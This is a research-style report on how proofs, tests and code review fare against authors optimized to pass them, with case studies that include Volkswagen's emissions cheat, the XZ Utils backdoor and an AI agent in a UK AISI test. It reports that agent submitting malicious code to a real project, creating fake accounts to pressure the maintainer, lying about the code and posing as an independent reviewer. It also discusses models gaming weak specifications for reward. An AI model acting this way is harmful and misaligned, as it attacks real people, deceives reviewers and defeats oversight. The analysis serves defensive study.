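A proof checker takes the program, the specification and the proof, all in a formal language, and tests each step of the proof against a fixed set of rules. The rules don't depend on what the program does, so the checker can be small. Lean, a language for proofs and programs, works this way. In Dafny, another such language, the author supplies only key facts, such as what remains true each time a loop repeats, and an automatic prover tries to fill in the rest. This saves the author work, but users have to trust the prover, which is much larger than a small proof checker.

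Suppose the specification had only the condition about order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof would be valid and about one line long. Adding conditions helps only if they rule out every wrong answer, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

| Condition added to correct order | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
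| None | The empty list |
| Same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Same length, and every input number appears | 1, 1, 3 |
| Every number occurs as often as in the input | None |

If training rewarded a model for any program with a valid proof, and the specification required only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list would get full reward with much less work than a real sorting function.

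### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed using proofs to decide whether to run a stranger's program. The usual alternative is a cryptographic signature, which shows who produced the code. Necula considered this weak, because even trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. Proof-carrying code puts the burden on the author instead:

1. The recipient publishes a *safety policy*, which defines what a program may do and under what conditions.
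2. The author sends the program along with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer derives from the program itself a logical statement that guarantees obedience if it is true.
4. The computer checks that the author's proof establishes this statement, and only then runs the program.

Because the recipient derives the statement, an author can't attach a valid proof about some other, harmless program. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

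Finding a proof may take a lot of time and skill, but the author has to do it only once. The recipient has to trust only the policy and a simple checking procedure, whose basic rules fit into a couple of pages of code. Checking also takes little computation. Necula used the method for small programs that select network packets inside an operating system. These programs ran ten times as fast as equivalents in a standard interpreted language, because the method let programmers write them in hand-tuned assembly language, which the processor runs almost directly.

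However, the proof guarantees only that the program follows the policy. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list, and its policy requires the function to read only permitted memory and return an integer. A function that always returned 0 would pass. This policy is enough if the goal is only to protect the operating system, but a user who needs the correct sum would need a stronger specification.

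### Bugs in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert, a C compiler and one of the best-known verified programs. They built a tool, Csmith, that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the others, its compiler probably had a bug.

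Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in CompCert too, including a handful of crashes. Six other bugs made it silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the part that first processes the source code, which the proof didn't cover. One made the compiler treat −1 as an unsigned number, which can't be negative, when comparing it with 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject numbers that were too large, and it did.

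Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found none in CompCert's middle stage, which had been proved correct. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the early stage, about six years of computer time spent on testing found no wrong code in the new version. Csmith, which generated the test programs, left out some common features, such as text strings and decimal numbers, so the tests are no evidence about those. But the developers couldn't foresee the random tests, which makes them a fair way to compare compilers, and CompCert did far better than the rest.

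Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines each. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
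|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to networks and disks | 11 | A server assumed that each client request arrives in one piece, and failed when one didn't |
| Specification | 2 | A test condition could never be false |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement. Such mistakes are common in systems without proofs. The researchers counted 12 in a one-year sample of bug reports from four widely used ones. They didn't compare the total numbers of bugs in verified and unverified systems, because the unverified systems had many more features and users.

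Because of the bug in the build tool, the tool would approve any program after a crash, even one that asserted a contradiction. The critical tool bugs all came from poor error handling in the code around the core that reasons about proofs, not from the core itself.

### A seven-line change that still passed

The other specification bug is the most relevant to an author optimized to pass the check. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and IronFleet's code made sure that the server carried it out only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned this protection off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think their specification had to cover it, but without the protection, a customer's payment could go through twice.

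Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a tool that makes random changes to chosen functions and keeps the changes that still pass. It rediscovered the necessary changes in three functions after averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts. They meant the tool to help developers find gaps in their specifications, but it also shows that an author needs little insight to exploit one, since a training process can easily make 8,015 attempts. However, a person told the tool which functions to change.

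The paper attributes the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A fault in proved code survives only if the specification or the tools also have a flaw that hides it. That would be a coincidence with ordinary faults, but it is the expected result when the author is optimized to pass the check, because selection leaves only the faults that such flaws hide.

### How well people judge specifications

Somebody must therefore check that the specification captures what users want. Researchers often say formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers making this claim about temporal logic, a notation for how things must change over time. None had tested it on anyone but the authors.

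They ran such a test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 simple capture-the-flag games on a grid. In each game, a specification limited how a robot could move, and the person had to decide whether every permitted route would win, some permitted route could lose, or no route was possible.

People averaged 45 percent correct. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who called all of them valid would have scored about 50 percent. People did fairly well on the valid ones but were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it.

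That mistake is worrying because a specification that allows a losing route has the same defect as one that allows an empty list. Showing the rules in English or as a diagram made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to make people search more carefully. Some of their 55 participants had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. Average accuracy was 65 percent, and these participants did not differ significantly from those who just answered. The improvement over 45 percent means little, because there were now only two possible answers and guessing would be right half the time.

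Most people in both experiments were not programmers, and the task was unfamiliar. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students taking a course on specifications did better, reading 63 to 89 percent of items correctly, depending on the type. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary software work. They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions with AI-written *postconditions* (conditions that must hold when a function finishes).

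The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The hardest example was a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. Its incorrect postcondition kept some of the repeats, and only 10 percent of the programmers noticed. More experienced programmers did no better. Explanations in plain English didn't help either. Vague explanations led to more mistakes than exact ones, and made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

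These incorrect postconditions were too strict, so they rejected some right answers. A proof attempt would often expose that problem, because a correct program could not pass. A postcondition that is too weak is more dangerous because a proof attempt would not expose it in this way. The experiment has only indirect evidence about weakness. Programmers rated how completely each postcondition described its function, and among the correct postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of just 0.18 with the number of bugs the postcondition could catch.

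Careful reviewers can do better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a person with experience in Lean compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions and had to support each reported error with a test case. This review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempted proof exposed one more. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed.

### Verified code written by AI

For a long time, the main objection to proofs was that experts needed too much time to write them. AI has weakened this objection considerably. DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, tests whether a model can restore missing hints so that the prover accepts each program. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score was about 68 percent in the original study and 89 percent when researchers later tried newer models. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026)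 reached 92.7 percent by letting a model revise its work in response to errors the prover reported.

Models that anyone can download also do well. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), the best of seven such models produced Dafny code that passed verification for 91 percent of a small set of problems. The paper suggests that this costs several thousand times less than having experts write the code. Even if that is right, the saving doesn't cover checking that the specification matches what the user meant.

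Large projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write both the code and the Lean proofs for 43 software projects, each with several connected parts. The strongest agent met more than 80 percent of the individual specifications, but it did not find the shared facts that the deeper proofs needed or keep whole projects consistent. These results are from August 2026, and the progress on DafnyBench suggests that agents may soon do better.

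AI agents can now also find mistakes in specifications that people wrote. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems, of which the best earlier system had fully solved one. Their best agent solved up to 59. It had little room to do better, because 80 of the benchmark's own specifications were arguably wrong, according to the agents. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18 problems.

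### Proofs of very little

Programs can pass verification at a high rate even when little has been proved about them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved, for example, that these programs would finish, but not that their answers would be right.

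The model left out postconditions because it was following an example in the method's instructions that had none, not because it was cheating. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting only the share of programs that pass verification. They propose a quick automatic check that every program has at least one postcondition referring to a separate specification.

Such a check can't show whether the specification is strong enough. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for 5, 3, 7 passes. When they required a separate specification for every program in their own system, 11 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 15 percent failed on a harder set. They caution that errors in the tests or tools could also have caused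 some of the failures.

These figures cover only programs that passed, so they are not miss rates. They also don't measure degradation. Vempaty and colleagues had the model revise programs that failed verification, but they didn't train it to pass.

Their system also solved only 8 percent of the harder set from start to finish. DafnyBench scores are much higher, partly because the model receives a finished program and specification and only has to supply hints. DafnyBench therefore doesn't test whether a model can write a specification from a description in ordinary language, and a proof can't catch mistakes made in that step.

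### Where an optimized author can still gain

Supporters of formal proof can fairly claim that the author's skill doesn't matter as long as the checker is sound, and no result in this section contradicts that. Critics reply that there can still be flaws in the specification, the checker, or the proof's assumptions about the surrounding machine and software. The bugs in CompCert and the three distributed systems were in such places.

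A proof checker can work perfectly and still miss every fault in a program optimized to pass it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90 percent of a program's ordinary faults would violate its formal specification. Proof catches all of those, so its miss rate is 10 percent. If an author optimized to pass the check then produces only faults that the specification allows, the miss rate rises by 90 percentage points to 100 percent.

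Proof is more effective than that figure suggests. It has removed nine tenths of the opportunities for error, and a reviewer knows that any remaining fault must be in one of the proof's assumptions. But when an author learns to exploit a human reviewer's habits, nobody can predict where the faults will be.

The checker is probably the easiest remaining weakness to address. It can be small, many projects can share it, and users can run a second one written by someone else. Assumptions about the environment are harder, because every new network, disk or processor adds more. Fonseca and colleagues built test tools that focused on the boundary between proved and unproved code. The tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team had studied those bugs before building them.

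The specification is the largest remaining weakness, especially when the program's author also writes it. If the user sets the specification before the author starts, the author can exploit only the gaps already in it. If the author writes it, as AI models increasingly do, training can favor specifications that look complete but are easy to satisfy. The user then depends again on a reader to judge whether the specification is right, and the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment missed half of the incorrect postconditions even though nobody had optimized these to fool them.

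Users can check some of a specification's strength by machine. For the sorting function, a short proof shows that only one output can satisfy both conditions for any given input, which rules out the empty list and every other wrong answer in the table. This doesn't work for specifications that deliberately allow several answers, such as one that accepts any shortest route between two towns. The check would also accept a specification that required descending order when the user wanted ascending order, so someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification.

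## Field evidence from incidents and working software teams

An incident can't provide a miss rate, but it can show which checks the code got past and what exposed it.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators certified diesel cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory and measuring the exhaust. The car followed a published schedule of speeds, and nobody examined its engine software. This was black-box testing with inputs that manufacturers knew in advance, so passing was no evidence about emissions in any other kind of driving.

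The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. The engineers published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides when tested on rollers in a laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

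Cars often pollute more on real roads than in a laboratory, for instance on hills, so the gap alone did not prove cheating. But the team also tested a BMW, which mostly stayed within the limit on similar roads. That result made an innocent explanation harder to believe, although one car is a small control group.

Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. In September 2015, about 16 months after the road results came out, Volkswagen admitted that its software, which was in around 11 million cars, recognized the official test and reduced emissions only during it.

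In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later analyzed the compiled programs from the cars' engine computers and worked out how the software recognized a test. They then built a tool to search for the same logic automatically. It found a possible cheat in more than 400 of about 900 versions of engine software, spanning eight years. They also found a different kind of cheat in Fiat Chrysler cars.

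The road test needed no knowledge of the code, and three cars were enough to reveal the problem. White-box analysis then explained the cause and showed how widespread the problem was. Road tests would have needed hundreds of cars to show the same spread. However, Contag and colleagues already knew that Volkswagen had cheated, so their success doesn't show that analysts would have found the cheat if they had examined the software in 2010 without a reason for suspicion.

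### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression program that comes with almost every version of Linux. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let an attacker take over servers through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. The person responsible, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful changes for more than two years and become one of the project's maintainers. Several other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person, had pressed the original maintainer to accept more help.

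Review had little chance of stopping the attack. Tan prepared the releases, so nobody else had to approve them. The files people downloaded differed from the public source code that a reviewer would normally read, and part of the malicious code was in files that were not readable source. As with Thompson's compiler, a reviewer could not tell from the source what the finished program would do.

One automatic check, a tool that detects improper use of memory, reported errors in the first of the two releases. A developer who prepared software for Fedora, a version of Linux, worked with Tan to resolve them. The backdoor was causing the errors, but the developer did not know this and relied on Tan's explanation.

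Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor while measuring small differences in speed. Freund noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A login attempt that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund remembered seeing odd memory errors a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to XZ Utils, and published the findings on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the first release containing the backdoor. The main Linux distributions had included it only in test versions.

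Ordinary functional tests would have passed, because SSH still accepted the right passwords and refused the wrong ones. Freund noticed a change in something that no specification mentioned. Tan could hardly have prepared for that measurement, so it had some of the value of a held-out test. But Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor and later said that finding it took a lot of coincidences. A team can't rely on such luck, and many flaws have no noticeable side effect.

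### The 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel

Two decades earlier, a simple comparison of records revealed an attempt to put a backdoor into the kernel, the core of Linux. The kernel's developers kept the official source code in BitKeeper, which recorded every approved change. Some developers preferred an older system, CVS, so the company behind BitKeeper ran a server with a CVS copy of the code.

In November 2003, someone broke into that server and added two lines to the copy. The lines looked like a routine check for invalid options and differed from a harmless one by a single character, but they would have let any user take full control of the computer.

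The change did not go through review, so the incident doesn't show that kernel reviewers would have missed it. An automatic process compared the copy with the official code and found a change that BitKeeper had no record of. Larry McVoy, who ran the company behind BitKeeper, reported the discrepancy to the other developers. After he posted the two lines, which were never in the official code, the developers quickly worked out what they did.

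This check tests whether a change has a record of approval, not whether the code is correct, so more convincing code would not have helped the attacker. The check should therefore keep working against changes that bypass the approval process, as long as the attacker can't also alter the official record. It doesn't protect against a flaw that someone approves. For example, Tan had the authority to publish XZ Utils releases. Comparing those releases with the public source would have revealed differences, but releases of such software normally include some extra generated files, so a person would still have had to notice which difference mattered.

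### An AI model that submitted malicious code

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested several AI models with a hacking exercise in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

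*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 had wrongly inferred that the project offered a way into the simulated network.

The maintainer rejected the code and closed the pull request after a warning from someone outside the project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies this person as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. When Demir pointed out the malicious code, the agent changed it and claimed that the earlier version was left over from private testing. The agent also used a second account to join the discussion and claim to have reviewed the change independently.

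Demir didn't know that both accounts belonged to an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and evaluated it with Claude's help, which confirmed that it was malicious.

Reading raised the suspicion, and running the code helped settle it. Although the fake accounts could weaken a reader's confidence, they had no effect on what the code did when it ran. The second account also shows that counting reviewers is risky, since two apparently separate approvals may both come from the author.

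AISI itself learned of the attack on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The unsanctioned behavior had begun on July 25, and there was no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

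One rejected pull request can't show how often maintainers would reject such code. A busier project, or one without a suspicious student, might have accepted it. The model also doesn't fully fit the definition of an optimized author, because nothing suggests anyone trained it to get code past this maintainer. But it did revise its code after a reader objected, as DARPA's Red Teams did between batches.

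*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers tested whether the behavior was a fluke. They restarted the task from just before the model submitted its code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

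When asked directly in the same situation, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared gave such answers but frequently attacked anyway. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

Because the maintainer was simulated, these trials measure how often models attempt an attack, not how often people catch one. They suggest that a team shouldn't count instructions to the code's author, or the author's own judgment of what is harmful, as a check on the code.

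### Cases that never become known

These four cases are a biased sample because they include only flaws that someone discovered, which are probably easier to find than the rest. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins, and the Volkswagen cars emitted gases that an instrument could measure. A list of known incidents therefore makes the methods that exposed them look more reliable than they are.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because review rarely attracts attention when it works. If AISI had not investigated its own test, the public record would probably show only that a small project had closed a suspicious pull request from an unknown account. Maintainers may have stopped many similar attempts without knowing who or what was behind them.

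An organization can reduce the bias by searching its own records instead of waiting for something to go wrong. After the July incident, AISI searched close to four million messages from past evaluations for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

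Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search that caught only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴). The known incidents may also be the kind that AI searches find easily, since Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for its first scan as well. To estimate the catch rate properly, someone would have to hide test cases of varying difficulty among the transcripts, much as experimenters seed faults in programs.

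### Measured review at software companies

Records from working teams show how much reviewing people do. The largest analysis, by Chen and Stratton (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, uses data from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. The data include code changes, tasks and calendar events.

Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI coding agents with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison separates the effect of adoption from trends that affect every firm. It assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which could be wrong if, for example, firms buy AI agents when they are about to expand.

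The August version of the paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarizes a November update with data up to August 2026. The update's sample is 720,542 developers at 655 firms, a figure that also appears in Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast about the paper.

| After a firm adopts AI coding agents | August version | November version |
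|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | Small increase, not significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from pull request to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

Completed tasks grew much less than code in both versions, which Chen and Stratton attribute to a bottleneck in review. The size of the gap is uncertain. The August estimates ruled out an increase in completed tasks above 12 percent, yet the November estimate is 13.7 percent. Agents may have improved in the additional five months, or the change in the sample may have raised the estimate.

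According to Woodruff, the active part of the review also took 58.5 percent longer, so the longer wait for approval was not only time spent in a queue. The August version also reports that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Both findings suggest that reviewers did not respond to the extra code by approving it unread.

Woodruff also reports an estimate that firms' total review labor rose by 43.4 percent. Lines of code rose by 44 percent, so review labor per line stayed about the same, though this is a rough comparison of two separate estimates. If it is right, firms haven't increased their review of each line to compensate for any faults in AI-written code that are harder to spot.

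The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is good news given how much more code developers were producing. But bug reports only cover faults that someone noticed, so code selected to pass review and tests could contain more hidden faults without an immediate increase in reports. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on failures in running systems, and that firms that pay to track their engineers are probably more disciplined than most.

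Hiring more developers wouldn't immediately give firms more reviewers who know the code, which limits how quickly they can expand review. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. METR's maintainers and the Hack-a-Vote students also knew the programs they checked. Reviewers new to the code might miss more flaws, but nobody has compared the two groups on the same flaws.

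The paper also includes a five-year simulation in which software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. These results depend on many assumptions and are not reliable forecasts. Woodruff expects such numbers to put managers under pressure to shorten reviews, and notes that better review and careless approval would both reduce the measured time to approval. A firm that rewarded teams for faster approval would therefore be optimizing its reviewers for a measure that doesn't distinguish between the two.

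### Agent-written changes on GitHub

Open-source projects may review AI-written code differently from the firms in Jellyfish's data. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyzed public pull requests on GitHub. Projects merged pull requests written by AI agents several times faster than those written by people, and discussed them less.

In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to that for human-written ones, about 14 percent. Projects seem to have stopped treating agent-written pull requests differently. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite another study, by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time.

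Agent-written code receives more independent review than human-written code if the developer who asked the agent to write it counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. In 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent.

The second way of counting is probably more useful for catching faults. Having the developer read the agent's code is better than having nobody read it, but the developer may still have the misunderstanding of the task that led to a faulty request. An agent can follow that request perfectly and produce an incorrect program that passes both the agent's own checks and the developer's review.

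### Developers' opinions about review

Most of Agarwal and colleagues' paper concerns what developers believe. They used a language model to sort the claims in 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review, then built a theory of how AI affects code review. The theory contains 64 causal claims, plus three relationships on which developers disagree. The researchers treat these sources as argument rather than a record of what teams do, and warn that enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell are overrepresented.

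LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, asked more specific questions in its survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents …* that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part and 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in showing that human reviewers can't keep up.

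In the survey, 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. This agrees with what Chen and Stratton measured, so the survey's sponsorship is less of a concern here. More respondents said reviews had slowed down since their teams adopted AI than said they had sped up (38 versus 25 percent).

The survey also found that 47 percent of respondents' organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. But 82 percent of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, so the agent's review may add to a person's review rather than replace it. Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggests, though, that the person may then concentrate on whatever the AI pointed out.

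Manual review may also be fairly superficial. Only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58 percent said they understood the purpose but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Review by that last group adds little to the tests, especially when the AI that wrote the code is optimized to pass them.

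In the survey, 68 percent of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer examination. 74 percent said a person always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer reports. This reduces false alarms, but it can't reveal faults the AI didn't report.

The respondents are describing their own workplaces, and their answers may be no more reliable than developers' earlier claims that they always consider security. They may overstate how much code they read or, if frustrated with AI, understate how well they understand it. Kerner does not report how LeadDev selected the respondents, so the percentages may not represent the industry.

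Few of their organizations could check these impressions against results. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organizations track "escaped defects", the faults that get past all checks and reach users, and 24 percent said they track nothing about code review. A team that doesn't track escaped defects would have trouble telling if its reviewers began to miss more faults. Tracking is also incomplete, because it includes only the defects that users or engineers eventually notice.
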